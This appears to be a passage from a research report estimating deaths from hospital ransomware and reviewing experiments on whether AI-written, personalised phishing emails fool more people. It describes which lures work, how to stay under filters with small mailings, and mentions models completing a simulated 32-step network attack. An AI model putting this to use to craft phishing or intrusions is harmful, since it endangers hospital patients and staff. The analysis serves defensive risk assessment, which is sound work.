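The WannaCry attack of May 2017, by contrast, does not seem to have increased deaths. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used national hospital records to compare the week of the attack with the rest of April to June 2017, and found no difference in deaths. The attack infected 34 English hospital trusts, which run the country's public hospitals. Admissions at infected trusts fell by about 6%, and the trusts cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments.

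The WannaCry attack was much shorter than the attacks in the Medicare study. It began on a Friday, and that evening a researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped it spreading. Infected hospitals were still disrupted for a week, but a typical ransomware gang does more lasting damage. Only five of the infected trusts had to divert ambulances. The 6% fall in admissions was about a third of the fall at the American hospitals.

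Ghafur and colleagues also counted only deaths in accident and emergency departments. England had 310 such deaths in the week of the WannaCry attack, compared with 360 the week before and 303 the week after. The count left out patients who were already on the wards, the group in which the Medicare study found extra deaths.

The test was also not very sensitive. The average trust had 0.3 deaths a day in its emergency department, and the estimated difference between infected and other trusts was zero, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.1. The top of that interval would be a rise of a third, about as large as the American result. Over the week, that would have meant roughly 20 more deaths at the infected trusts, and the study could easily have missed them. Ghafur and colleagues call mortality a crude measure of harm.

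*Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of English hospitals' computer systems, has a result in the opposite direction. It included the attack as one of several background factors and found that affected hospitals had a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. Such indexes usually set the expected number of deaths at 100, so this would be a rise of around 7% over the whole year. One week of disruption in May can't plausibly have caused that. Hospitals running outdated software in 2017 probably had other problems too, which are a likelier explanation.

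WannaCry is therefore weak evidence about attacks in which a gang breaks into one hospital group and locks its systems for weeks. It does show that a short outage can pass without a detectable increase in deaths.

### Harm short of death

Deaths are the easiest harm to count, but most patients whose care suffers do not die. In a September 2026 review, Straw and colleagues collected 59 published studies from 13 countries and searched Reddit for accounts by patients and staff. They listed 316 separate harms, 132 from the studies and 184 from Reddit.

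Cancer patients are often among those affected, because radiotherapy depends on computers that hold the details of each earlier dose. During the 2021 attack on Ireland's health service, five patients had their radiotherapy interrupted partway through, which gives a tumour time to grow back. At one cancer centre, outpatient visits fell by 41% immediately after an attack, and visits for infusions such as chemotherapy fell by 63%. Where the software that stores chemotherapy plans went down, doctors had to reconstruct the doses from memory.

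Other harms are less obvious. In one study of patients with broken hips, the share who developed pressure sores in hospital rose from 2.1% before an attack to 3.1% afterwards. Staff on Reddit described bed alarms that no longer worked and doors that would not open in an emergency. One wrote that it took six hours to get morphine orders for a dying patient.

Straw and colleagues list 316 ways an attack can hurt people but do not estimate how often each happens. They did not try to pool the studies, 40 of which were qualitative. Clinicians on the team checked the Reddit posts for relevance but could not confirm that the events took place. Official reports, by contrast, are likely to omit some problems, because some staff said that they had been discouraged from reporting them and feared for their jobs. The deaths in the Medicare study are therefore only part of the harm, and there is no good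 estimate of the rest.

### Individual deaths

Three deaths come up repeatedly in discussions of ransomware, and the evidence about the cause is different in each.

In September 2020, a ransomware attack disabled the university hospital in Düsseldorf, and a woman died after her ambulance had to go to a hospital in another city. Prosecutors in Cologne considered a charge of negligent homicide but did not pursue it, concluding that she had been so ill that the delay probably made no difference. News outlets had attributed her death to ransomware, and some articles still do, including one by SecureWorld (2024).

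The second death followed a birth at Springhill Memorial Hospital in Alabama in July 2019. The hospital had been without its computers for eight days, according to *Media Framing and Portrayals of Ransomware Impacts on Informatics, Employees, and Patients*, a review of press coverage. The screen that shows babies' heart rates at the nurses' station was not working. The baby was born with the umbilical cord around her neck and a severe brain injury, and died nine months later. The doctor wrote in text messages, later used as evidence in the mother's lawsuit, that the outcome was preventable and that she would have performed a caesarean if she had seen the heart readings. The hospital denied responsibility and settled, so no court ruled on the cause. The doctor's messages are strong evidence that the outage mattered, though she had an interest in who was blamed.

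The clearest case of patient harm is the 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. Hospitals cancelled operations and transfusions, and there were reportedly 170 cases of patient harm. In June 2025, King's College Hospital's trust confirmed that one patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its investigation found that several factors contributed to the death, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack. The hospital counts exclude this death because the attack was on a supplier.

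Individual cases will always be a poor guide to how many patients ransomware attacks kill. Most people who die in hospital were already seriously ill, and a doctor can rarely say whether a faster scan would have saved a particular patient. The Medicare study estimated about 70 deaths but did not identify individual patients.

### Heart attacks after data breaches

A 2019 study by Choi, Johnson and Lehmann is often cited as evidence that cyberattacks kill, but it looked at what happened after data breaches. It compared American hospitals that had reported a breach with hospitals that had not, and found up to 36 more deaths per 10,000 heart attack patients in the years after a breach. Patients also waited longer for an electrocardiogram, the test that detects a heart attack.

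Most of those breaches did not shut anything down. The government's register includes lost laptops and employees who looked at records they were not authorized to see. Choi and colleagues attributed the deaths to the tighter security hospitals adopted afterwards, which made it slower for doctors and nurses to log in and reach a patient's records. The effect lasted for years, whereas a ransomware victim's patient numbers recover within weeks.

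The result cannot be used to estimate the harm per shutdown, but it suggests that defences can also harm patients. If hospitals respond to better phishing emails by adding logins that slow down emergency care, some patients may be worse off even if no attack succeeds.

### Deaths per attack

Estimating the harm that follows from a first message requires an estimate of deaths per attack. Neprash and colleagues estimate that ransomware killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021, about one a month, according to Straw and colleagues. The draft counts 74 attacks on hospitals over those years, which implies about one Medicare death per attack.

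The published total of 69 to 76 deaths is consistent with the number of Medicare patients likely to have been in the hospitals when the attacks began. Rises of 1.27 and 1.40 percentage points would produce 69 and 76 deaths among about 5,430 patients, which is an average of 37 patients at each of the 148 attacked hospitals for which Neprash and colleagues give details. The average attacked hospital admitted 3,334 Medicare patients in 2019, or about nine a day. If each stayed for a typical four or five days, 37 to 46 would be in a bed at any one time, so the average of 37 is at the low end of the expected range.

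An older estimate of 42 to 67 deaths is still cited. SecureWorld attributes it to the group's 2022 paper, but that paper counted attacks, and the figures match the draft of the Medicare study. Dividing them by the draft's estimated effects of 0.77 and 1.23 percentage points gives about 5,450 patients either way. The number of patients hardly changed between the two versions of the study, so the total rose because the estimated effect did.

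The estimate of one death per attack is too low for patients as a whole because it counts only those whose bills Medicare pays directly. It leaves out everyone with a private Medicare plan and nearly everyone under 65. People over 65 account for most deaths in American hospitals, and Medicare directly paid the bills of somewhat more than half of people in that age group in the years studied, so the study probably covered a little under half of the patients at risk. Doubling the figure gives two deaths per attack. This is a judgement that assumes an attack raises the risk for other patients in the same proportion.

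The total also seems to leave out people who arrived after the attack began. In the draft, the death rate among patients admitted in the first week rose by 0.43 to 0.54 percentage points. An attacked hospital would admit about 53 Medicare patients that week, and the average attack hit two hospitals, so this adds about half a death per attack, or one after doubling. McGlave and colleagues warn that the first-week result is less reliable than the main one because a hospital under attack changes which patients it takes, so these deaths belong in the high estimate, not the middle one.

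- **Low: 0.3 deaths per attack.** This takes the bottom of the interval for the main result (0.41 points) and counts only the Medicare patients in the study.
- **Middle: 2 deaths per attack.** This takes the main result and doubles it to cover other patients.
- **High: 4 deaths per attack.** This takes the top of the interval (2.13 points, or 1.6 deaths per attack), adds the half death among new arrivals, and doubles the sum.

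The low figure would be lower if many of the deaths would have happened within weeks anyway. The high figure excludes deaths at neighbouring hospitals and in ambulances.

All three are averages over every attack in the database, including those that did little damage. They describe attacks from 2016 to 2021. Since then, the share of attacks that end with locked data has more than halved in the Sophos survey. If hospitals have improved as much as that suggests, an average attack now kills fewer people, and the middle figure of two is more likely to be too high than too low.

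## How often hospital staff are fooled, and what follows a click

Many hospitals send harmless phishing emails to their own staff and count who clicks the link, so there is good data on how often staff are fooled. Three studies report such tests. None set out to test AI-written messages, so they show how easily phishing fools hospital staff without language models.

### Click rates in three studies

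The largest study is *Assessment of Employee Susceptibility to Phishing Attacks at US Health Care Institutions* (Gordon, Wright and colleagues, 2019). It pools 95 test campaigns that six American health care institutions ran between 2011 and 2018. Staff clicked on 14.2% of nearly 3 million emails. The median campaign had a click rate of 16.7%, and the institutions' medians ranged from 7.4% to 30.7%. All six had security teams organised enough to run such tests, so Gordon and colleagues think the rates may be higher elsewhere. They consider hospitals easy targets because staff turnover is high, new trainees arrive constantly, and outsiders can often guess an employee's email address.

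*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received about one test phishing email a month. The emails used ten lures, all from the template library of Proofpoint, which sells email security and phishing tests.

The average click rate across all the emails was about 13%, close to the figure from Gordon and colleagues, but the rate varied widely among the ten lures. Two emails about a problem with the recipient's account fooled fewer than 2% of staff. Five others fooled between 7% and 11%, and one about a traffic ticket fooled 19%. Emails about the dress code and the vacation policy fooled 28% and 31%. Rates differed even between similar subjects, as an email about enrolling for benefits fooled only 7.6%,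 far fewer than the one about vacation.

A low click rate in one month is also a poor guide to how many people will eventually click. About 10% of staff clicked in the first month, but by the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had ignored seven earlier emails.

The third study, *Phishing simulation exercise in a large hospital* (Rizzoni, Magalini and colleagues, 2022), tested how much it helps attackers to know what is going on inside the hospital. The Policlinico Gemelli in Rome, which has over 1,500 beds, sent 2,656 staff a generic phishing email and another 2,657 one about a training course that staff were required to complete at the time. The generic email drew clicks from 7% of recipients and the customised one from 55%. Everyone in the second group received the same text, so the email was tailored to the hospital but not to individual recipients.

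The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of customising. The hospital made the generic email deliberately clumsy by using an automatic translator, and its own staff chose the subject of the customised one, with knowledge an outsider might not have. But more than half of the recipients clicked on the customised email even though it also contained an obvious grammatical error and came from the same implausible sender.

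This matters because a language model's most obvious benefit to a phisher is fluent writing. In Rome, a relevant subject made up for bad grammar. In San Diego, a stock template fooled nearly a third of staff, so an attacker with the right lure could already do very well without AI. It is harder to know which lure will work at a particular hospital. A language model that can search the web may help with that, and experiments with AI-written emails have begun to measure how much.

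### What training achieves

If training made staff much harder to fool, it could offset better phishing emails. The San Diego trial is the best test of this in a hospital. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned staff to five groups. Control group members who clicked on a test email saw an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw one of four kinds of training page, some with general advice and some with advice about the email that had just fooled them.

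Trained staff were 9.5% less likely to click than the control group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The click rate varied by 29 percentage points depending on the lure. The mandatory annual security course made no detectable difference. Staff who had just finished it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year or more before.

One reason is that staff usually didn't finish the training. They closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the type of training, and completed only 24% of sessions. People who finished an interactive session were 19% less likely to click later than people who received one and did not finish. Some of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to finish. People who completed several non-interactive sessions were more likely to click later, but they must have already clicked several times to receive that many.

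Gordon and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. The odds of a click were about two-thirds lower after an institution's tenth campaign than during its first five. They had no control group, so easier lures or other security measures could explain some of the fall. The San Diego trial tested only the training page. Its control group also received the monthly fake phishing emails, so the trial can't show whether those emails reduce clicks. Regular testing may make staff more wary, or just better at recognising tests. Either way, more than half of the staff in San Diego clicked within eight months, so a hospital can't rely on training to make up for an improvement in phishing emails.

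### The chance that at least one person clicks

An attacker usually needs only one person to fall for an email. If the click rate is p and n people receive the email, the chance that a given person does not click is 1 − p. The chance that nobody clicks is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one click is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Raising the click rate from 4% to 10% has very different effects depending on n:

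| Recipients | Chance of at least one click at p = 4% | At p = 10% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% | 2.5 times |
| 5 | 18% | 41% | 2.2 times |
| 10 | 34% | 65% | 1.9 times |
| 50 | 87% | 99.5% | 1.1 times |

The better email more than doubles the chance of at least one click when an attacker emails five people, but adds little when the attacker can email 50.

The formula assumes that recipients decide independently, each with the same chance of clicking. But recipients of one email all see the same lure, which may suit the whole hospital or nobody in it. The ten San Diego lures had an average click rate of 12.6%, and at that rate the formula gives a 74% chance of at least one click among ten recipients. An attacker who picks one of the ten lures at random, however, will sometimes pick one that few people click and sometimes one that many do. Calculating the chance for each lure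 separately and then averaging gives 62%.

Some people are also more likely to click than others, which matters when an attacker emails the same person repeatedly. San Diego staff received about 7.5 emails each on average. The formula predicts that about 64% would have clicked at least once if everyone had been equally likely to click. The actual figure was 56%, because some people clicked several times and others never did.

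A recipient who recognises the email as phishing may warn colleagues or report it, and the hospital can then delete the remaining copies. This makes large mailings less effective than the formula predicts. A more convincing email would presumably prompt fewer and later warnings, an advantage to the attacker that click rates do not measure.

### Why the click rate is not the break-in rate

The link in a test email leads to a harmless page. In a real attack, the recipient usually has to do something more after clicking, such as type in a password or open a file, and some people will stop at that point. None of the three studies measured how many would have continued, so the share of recipients who would have given an attacker something useful is lower than the click rate by an unknown amount.

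In the San Diego study, the hospital also set its Microsoft email service to let the test messages through. The click rates therefore describe what happens after an email has reached an inbox, and many phishing emails never do. In two of the months, a setup error left one group of staff without the exemption, and the filter quarantined nearly all of that group's emails. The filter may have recognised them so easily because they came from a well-known library of templates.

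### Email filters

Published figures on how much phishing gets through filters depend heavily on who measured it. Microsoft puts its miss rate for malicious email at 0.003%, according to Campus Technology's *Email Security Transparency Dashboard Added to Office 365 Defender* (2025). If that is a share of all email, about 150,000 malicious messages would still get through each day, since Microsoft screens 5 billion emails daily (*Digital Defense Report*, 2025). Virus Bulletin (2026), which tests security products, reports that Microsoft 365's basic filter let through none of 3,704 phishing samples in May 2026.

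Proofpoint, which competes with Microsoft, reports a different result in *Seeing the Full Picture*, based on trials at 696 organisations where both companies' filters were running. At the median organisation, 27.1% of the threats that Proofpoint blocked had got past Microsoft's filter. Microsoft (2026) has published its own comparison, in which its filter missed fewer serious threats than any competitor's. Both companies have an interest in the outcome. Laboratory samples may also be easier to catch than the emails that real organisations receive, which would help to explain why the same filter can score 100% in one test and much worse in another.

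A filter can also remove a message after delivery, once it detects the threat. In Proofpoint's trials, Microsoft took a median of about 42 minutes to detect threats that Proofpoint had already blocked, and some staff will have read their email by then.

Filters do worst with messages that contain nothing technically suspicious. Cisco's *Independent Testing Confirms Secure Email Threat Defense's Email Security Strength* reports that Cisco's product let through six of 26 test emails that impersonated a boss or a supplier and had no link or attachment. With so few samples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. Before the hospital in Rome began its phishing tests, someone posing as its director sent an email of this kind asking the head of purchasing to transfer money. The head of purchasing became suspicious and checked with the director by another route.

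Better writing could help attackers here, because filters judge an email partly by its text. They also look at the sender, the destination of any link and the number of similar messages arriving at once, and rewriting the text does not hide a suspicious sender or link. Several studies have looked at the text alone or at filters as a whole:

- *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that AI-written phishing emails resemble legitimate ones more closely than older phishing emails do. This is a reason to expect more of them to get through, but it is a comparison of texts and not of delivery rates.
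- *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites earlier research in which Gmail's filter, Proofpoint and the free filter SpamAssassin became substantially less accurate when a language model had reworded the phishing emails.
- *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* tested Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo on 63 emails written by GPT-4o. Teesside University, whose researchers ran the test, takes the view that many traditional filters can no longer cope with such messages. The sample is too small to say how much worse they have become.
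- *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) sent batches of 100 automated emails to Gmail, Yahoo and university accounts. The paper's own detection tool, EmailKnight, flagged every phishing email, with AI-written and traditional lures alike. An existing product, MailWasher, exposed faked links but did not flag the emails as phishing. People who test their own tool usually get good results, so this mostly shows that detection is possible.

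Defenders can use language models too. Heiding and colleagues tested five as phishing detectors, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, caught 97.25% of the phishing emails in a larger set without flagging any legitimate ones. Much stronger models are available now. These studies suggest that rewording phishing emails weakens older text-based filters and that newer filters can recover at least part of the loss, but they do not show how many more phishing emails reach a typical hospital's inboxes.

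The larger the mailing, the more getting past the filter matters relative to the click rate. A filter tends to treat copies of the same email alike, as it did with the test emails in San Diego. If q is the chance that a mailing gets through, p is the click rate and n is the number of recipients, the chance of at least one click is q × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ). Suppose q is 5% and the attacker writes to 50 people. Increasing the click rate from 4% to 10% raises the chance of at least one click only from 4.4% to 5.0%. Doubling q to 10% and leaving the click rate at 4% raises it to 8.7%.

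Large mailings can trigger spam filters. In the second round of tests in Rome, the filter sent 1,600 of 2,700 emails to the junk folder because so many had arrived from one address in a short time. The click rate fell from 55% to 21% of all emails sent, but was still 51% of those that reached the inbox. Rizzoni and colleagues think that a smaller number of well-addressed emails would have got past the filter. If so, a careful attacker will write to few enough people that the click rate matters a great deal.

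### Multi-factor login

According to Microsoft's 2025 report, multi-factor login reduces the risk of account takeover by more than 99%. But more than 97% of the attacks on accounts that Microsoft detects are attempts to guess passwords, and only 0.24% relay a login through a fake page. Multi-factor login could fail against every relayed login and still stop more than 99% of all attacks, so the figure doesn't show what share of phishing attacks it stops.

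Relaying a login no longer takes much skill. Tycoon2FA, which criminals have been able to rent since August 2023, provides fake login pages that do it for them. Its activity fell 54% between December 2025 and January 2026, and Microsoft thinks its own legal and technical action against the service may partly explain the drop.

Phishing-resistant login methods, such as security keys and passkeys, stop this kind of attack because they don't work on a page with the wrong address. Microsoft (2026) lists them among the best safeguards in its yearly report. Ho and colleagues also think hospitals would benefit more from security keys, and from password managers that fill in passwords only on the right site, than from training.

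Hospitals are unevenly protected. Microsoft's 2025 report describes rural health care as having high staff turnover, scattered control over IT and inconsistent use of multi-factor login. Unlike most employers, hospitals also have a patient-safety reason to be cautious about security measures that slow logins, since the study of heart attack patients after data breaches suggested that slower logins can harm patients.

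A better-written email brings more people to a relay page, but it doesn't make the page work any better or get it past a security key. Language models could therefore help attackers a good deal against a hospital that uses ordinary login codes, but very little against one that uses phishing-resistant login for everyone, unless the attacker persuades the help desk to reset the account.

### Detection

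Once inside, an intruder has to explore the network, take over more powerful accounts and start the ransomware before anyone removes them. Security software on the hospital's computers looks for signs of these steps. Microsoft reports that the number of ransomware attacks that got as far as locking data grew by 7% in the year to mid-2025, compared with 102% the year before, and credits such software for the slowdown. In one attack on a shipping company, the software stopped the encryption 68 seconds after it began.

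These defences often have gaps. In 30% of the ransomware cases Microsoft investigated, the attackers exploited exemptions in the victim's antivirus settings. In about 79%, they used the kind of remote-management software that IT departments use, which makes intruders harder to spot. In hospitals, patient monitors, laboratory machines, tablets and staff phones also connect to the network, and each is a possible way in. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and nobody did in Ireland.

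Defenders may also have much less time than the eight weeks they had in Ireland. Microsoft (2026), in a summary of its latest report, describes a ransomware gang that locked a victim's data as little as 24 hours after first getting in. That gang got in through a software flaw, but a gang that starts with a stolen password could presumably move as fast.

Better-written emails make no difference to any of this, but language models may help intruders at this stage by doing some of the technical work. The same summary describes a test in which two models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, each completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network without human help. The network had no defenders, so the test does not show whether detection would have stopped them.

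### Limits on account rights

An intruder's initial access depends on whose account he has. A billing clerk's account should not reach the servers that hold patient records, while an administrator's may reach nearly everything. Microsoft's 2026 report says attackers consistently exploit unnecessary privileges. It recommends strict limits on powerful accounts but gives no figure for how many attacks such limits stop.

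Gordon and colleagues explain why hospitals find this difficult. Many employees have logins for several systems, including patient records, and affiliated practices and government agencies need access too. The systems also depend on one another, so a failure in the laboratory network soon affects doctors waiting for results. If a hospital restricts access too tightly, a nurse may be unable to open the record of a patient who has just arrived on her ward.

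Good writing can help the attacker again once they control an employee's account. Microsoft has seen intruders use a compromised account to send phishing emails to others in the same organisation. These emails come from a real colleague's address, and the mailbox shows the intruder current projects, suppliers and how the owner writes. In Rome, one piece of local knowledge was enough to get more than half of the recipients to click. A language model could read a stolen mailbox and write a plausible message from its owner within minutes, whereas a human intruder who doesn't speak the language well might not manage it. None of the hospital studies tested emails from a colleague's real account, so the size of this effect is unknown.

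### Access brokers

The person who deceives an employee may not be the one who locks the servers. Access brokers are criminals who break into organisations and sell the access to others, including ransomware gangs. According to Microsoft's 2025 report, Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums, identified 368 brokers in a year, with more than 4,000 victims, 150 of them in health care and life sciences. Brokers got in with stolen, phished or guessed logins 80% of the time and through software flaws 17% of the time. Microsoft (2026) describes brokers, password thieves and ransomware gangs as specialised parts of a single criminal economy.

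Brokers who trade in stolen logins make it more likely that a click ends in a shutdown. A petty criminal who obtains a nurse's password may not know how to attack a hospital, but he can sell the password to someone who does. An unskilled phisher's attempt can therefore be serious, because a skilled gang may carry out the rest of the attack. Language models help newcomers most, and that help matters more than it would if every gang did its own phishing.

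More stolen logins will not necessarily lead to more attacks, though, because a gang can work on only so many victims at a time. Each extra login could lead to another shutdown if gangs are short of hospitals to attack, but if brokers already offer more access to hospitals than gangs can use, extra logins will mostly lower the price. Intel 471's figures cover the brokers and their victims but not how many logins went unsold.

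## Whether AI-written emails fool more people

The phishing tests at the hospitals in San Diego and Rome suggest that the subject of an email matters much more than its grammar. A language model can improve both by correcting the text and by looking up a recipient on the web to choose a subject that suits them. To measure how much this helps, researchers send AI-written phishing emails and ordinary ones to comparable groups of people and divide the first click rate by the second to get the success multiplier. A multiplier of 2 means that recipients are twice as likely to click when the email is AI-written.

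Few researchers have tested whether AI-written emails fool more people. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 studies of AI-written phishing and found that most check whether the emails look like plausible phishing, while fewer measure whether anyone clicks, gives away information or pays. They warn against treating convincing text as evidence that the phishing works. The best evidence on clicks comes from two experiments, a large one with weak models and a small one with a stronger model.

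### The experiment at a German university

Czybik and colleagues ran the large experiment as part of regular phishing training at the Technical University of Braunschweig, and presented it at a security conference in August 2026. It covered 7,741 employees, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students. The team searched the web for each person's email address and found public information about 4,010 of them. Small language models summarised that information and used it to write each of these people a personalised email, usually about a conference, a collaboration or a seminar.

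There were four groups:

- 3,310 people were sent an email that AI had personalised.
- 100 people were sent an email that a senior researcher with experience of phishing had written for them. He or she had the same web pages as the models, and spent five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each person.
- 2,165 people were sent the same AI-written generic email, an invitation to a staff survey.
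- 2,166 people were sent the same human-written generic email, a request to change a password.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Clicks per delivered email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Human, personalised | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| AI, generic | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Human, generic | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues report a click rate of 10.0% for AI-personalised emails, but they divided clicks by emails sent for that group and by emails delivered for the other three. Using emails delivered for the AI-personalised group as well gives 10.4%.

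In the abstract on the conference's website, Czybik and colleagues write that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate. The paper's figure is 2.74 times, which compares all personalised emails, including those the researcher wrote by hand, with all generic ones. Without the handwritten emails, it is 2.6. *AI Goes Phishing*, a news page from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, has "three times" in its headline and 2.4 times in its text. The 2.4 appears to be the published 10.0% click rate divided by the 4.1% rate for the human-written generic email.

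### Comparing people who have public profiles

The personalised and generic emails went to different kinds of people, which is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Personalising an email required public information about the recipient, so everyone who got a personalised email had some on the web. Of those who got a generic email, 86% had none. People without public information clicked less in general, perhaps because many of their accounts were inactive. They clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails that reached them, compared with 5.9% for people with public information. So part of the apparent effect of personalisation comes from differences between the recipients.

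Fortunately, Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to 600 people with public information, whom they had picked at random. The fair comparison is between these people and those who got personalised emails:

| Recipients with public information | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate | AI-personalised rate divided by this rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | – |
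| AI, generic | 264 | 18 | 6.8% | 1.5 (0.96 to 2.4) |
| Human, generic | 283 | 14 | 4.9% | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.5) |
| Both generic emails together | 547 | 32 | 5.9% | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.5) |

AI personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. The interval is wide because only 32 people in the comparison group clicked. Compared with the AI-written generic email alone, the difference could just barely be due to chance.

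The university's system delivered 88.6% of the human-written generic emails but only 80.1% of the AI-written ones, although the researchers had split the recipients at random. Dead addresses should have been equally common in both groups, so something else must have stopped some of the AI-written emails. The gap makes little difference to the result, since dividing clicks by emails sent gives a multiplier of 1.9 instead of 1.8.

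A comparison with earlier tests at the same university gives a similar result. In 2024, generic password emails fooled 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff, or 6.0% overall. The 10.4% rate for AI-personalised emails is 1.7 times the overall 2024 rate. The comparison is rough, because the tests took place at different times and the earlier ones included people without public profiles.

### What the multiplier of 1.8 includes

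The personalised emails differed from the generic ones in topic as well as in personal detail. An invitation to a conference may appeal to academics more than a password request, whoever writes it. Topic alone can change click rates by as much as AI did in this experiment. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, without AI, in which researchers sent phishing emails in eight versions to 7,225 undergraduates. An email threatening the student's course registration fooled 37.3% of recipients, compared with an average of 13.3% across all eight versions. When an experiment compares one AI-written email with one human-written email, the choice of topics may therefore affect the result more than who wrote them.

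Personalisation also worked for only some of the people who had public profiles. Czybik and colleagues divided them into three equal groups by the length of the profile that the models had produced:

- Among people with short or medium profiles, 12.4% clicked on the personalised email and 6.0% on a generic one.
- Among people with long profiles, the figures were 6.3% and 5.5%, so personalisation made almost no difference.

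Czybik and colleagues suggest that emails based on long profiles were less convincing because the models paraphrased the profiles and lost concrete details. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the median email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% of the words in a shorter one. Another possibility is that people with long public profiles tend to be senior academics, who receive many real conference invitations and have learned to ignore doubtful ones.

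Czybik and colleagues regard their click rates as a lower bound, and BIFOLD also expects the true effect to be larger. One reason is that the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. In a trial with a few volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than they did. The human writer also got more than twice as many clicks as the models from the same information, so there is good reason to expect that stronger models would do better.

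The other reason is that the university had warned its staff. A week before the first phishing email, it sent everyone a briefing with training material and told them to delete anything suspicious. The warning probably lowered all the click rates, but its effect on the ratio between them is unclear. The human-written generic email closely resembled messages from earlier training, so the warning may have protected staff against that email better than against a personal invitation, which would have made the multiplier larger.

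The researchers arranged for the university's spam filter to let their emails through, so the click rates apply to emails that have already reached an inbox. When they tested their emails against the filter, it flagged only one of 3,949. They do not report a comparison with ordinary phishing emails, so this result does not show that AI-written emails get through more often. They point out that the filter could have caught the campaign by its sender names, which they reused.

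The handwritten emails show how much room the models had to improve. They fooled 24 of 99 people (24.2%, with an interval from 17% to 34%). That is 4.1 times the rate for generic emails among people with public information, and 2.3 times the rate for AI-personalised emails. However, one skilled researcher wrote them all, and other experts might do better or worse.

### Generic emails written by AI

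In Braunschweig, the AI-written generic email did no better than the human-written one. Their click rates were 3.7% and 4.1% respectively, a ratio of 0.9 with an interval from 0.7 to 1.3. If language models helped attackers mainly by improving their prose, the AI-written email should have done better. The two emails had different subjects, so this comparison has the same weakness as the others, but it shows no sign of a large gain from having AI write the text.

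Earlier large trials reached similar conclusions, according to the summary by Czybik and colleagues. All three used the same text for many recipients:

- Bethany and colleagues ran an experiment with 9,129 participants at a university. They studied lateral phishing, in which the email seems to come from inside the recipient's own organisation. AI-written emails could match the ones that people wrote.
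- Weinz and colleagues sent emails to staff at organisations of different sizes, with 36,699 participants in all. Click rates passed 30%, particularly at smaller companies, and the AI-written emails beat traditional phishing in some cases.
- Sniegowski, in a master's thesis with 23,743 participants, used models that had received extra training for the task. Their emails often seemed more credible than ordinary phishing.

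Bethany's result suggests that an intruder writing to colleagues from a stolen account can use a model instead of a human writer without getting fewer clicks, but not that the model fools more people than a competent human would.

The results fit the hospital tests in Rome and San Diego. Attackers could already get correct English by copying a template, so a model that supplies only correct English adds little for most of them. It may add more in languages where criminals have few good templates, but none of these trials tested that.

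### A stronger model and fewer people

Heiding and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model than those used in Braunschweig. They recruited 101 volunteers around universities with flyers and emails, offering each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field of work and agreed to receive what the researchers described as targeted marketing emails. Each person got one of four kinds of email.

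The paper gives the click rates as percentages, and the counts below are the ones that fit them.

| Email | Clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, adapted from real spam | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4–29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| AI alone | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| AI with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |

The AI emails got 4.7 times as many clicks as the control emails, which were adapted spam (interval 1.5 to 14), and about as many as the human experts' email (ratio 1.0, interval 0.6 to 1.7). The experiment is good evidence that the AI emails beat the adapted spam, but much weaker evidence that AI equals human experts, because with groups this small the AI could be two-fifths worse or two-thirds better.

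The human baseline was also not very demanding. The experts wrote one email for the whole group, offering a place on a research project broad enough to interest students in any subject, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the experts' approach worked because everyone in the group had a university connection, and would do worse with a more varied audience. In 11 of the 24 human emails, a formatting mistake also spread the link over most of the last paragraph. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 (38%) who got the email as intended. These numbers are too small to show whether the mistake increased clicks.

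The control emails, by contrast, were weak lures, because they were real spam that the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it. The researchers left out several other control emails that filters had rejected, whereas no filter blocked an AI-written one. The click rates therefore don't reflect one possible advantage of the AI emails, that more of them would have got past the filters.

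The volunteers' explanations suggest that personal details were part of why the AI emails worked. About 40% of those who got AI emails mentioned personalisation as a reason to trust the message, compared with about 20% in the human expert group and nobody in the control group. The AI's research was accurate and useful for 88% of people and concerned the wrong person for 4%. The volunteers had made this easier by telling the researchers where they studied or worked.

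The 54% click rate, often quoted without these details, is a poor guide to how many hospital employees would click. The volunteers had signed up to receive emails about their interests, so opening one was close to what they had agreed to do. In Braunschweig, where staff had just been told to be careful, the corresponding rate was 10.4%. The rate for a nurse who expects neither a study nor a phishing test could be anywhere between the two. Ratios between click rates are more likely to hold in other settings than the rates themselves, but even the ratios differ by a factor of two and a half between the experiments.

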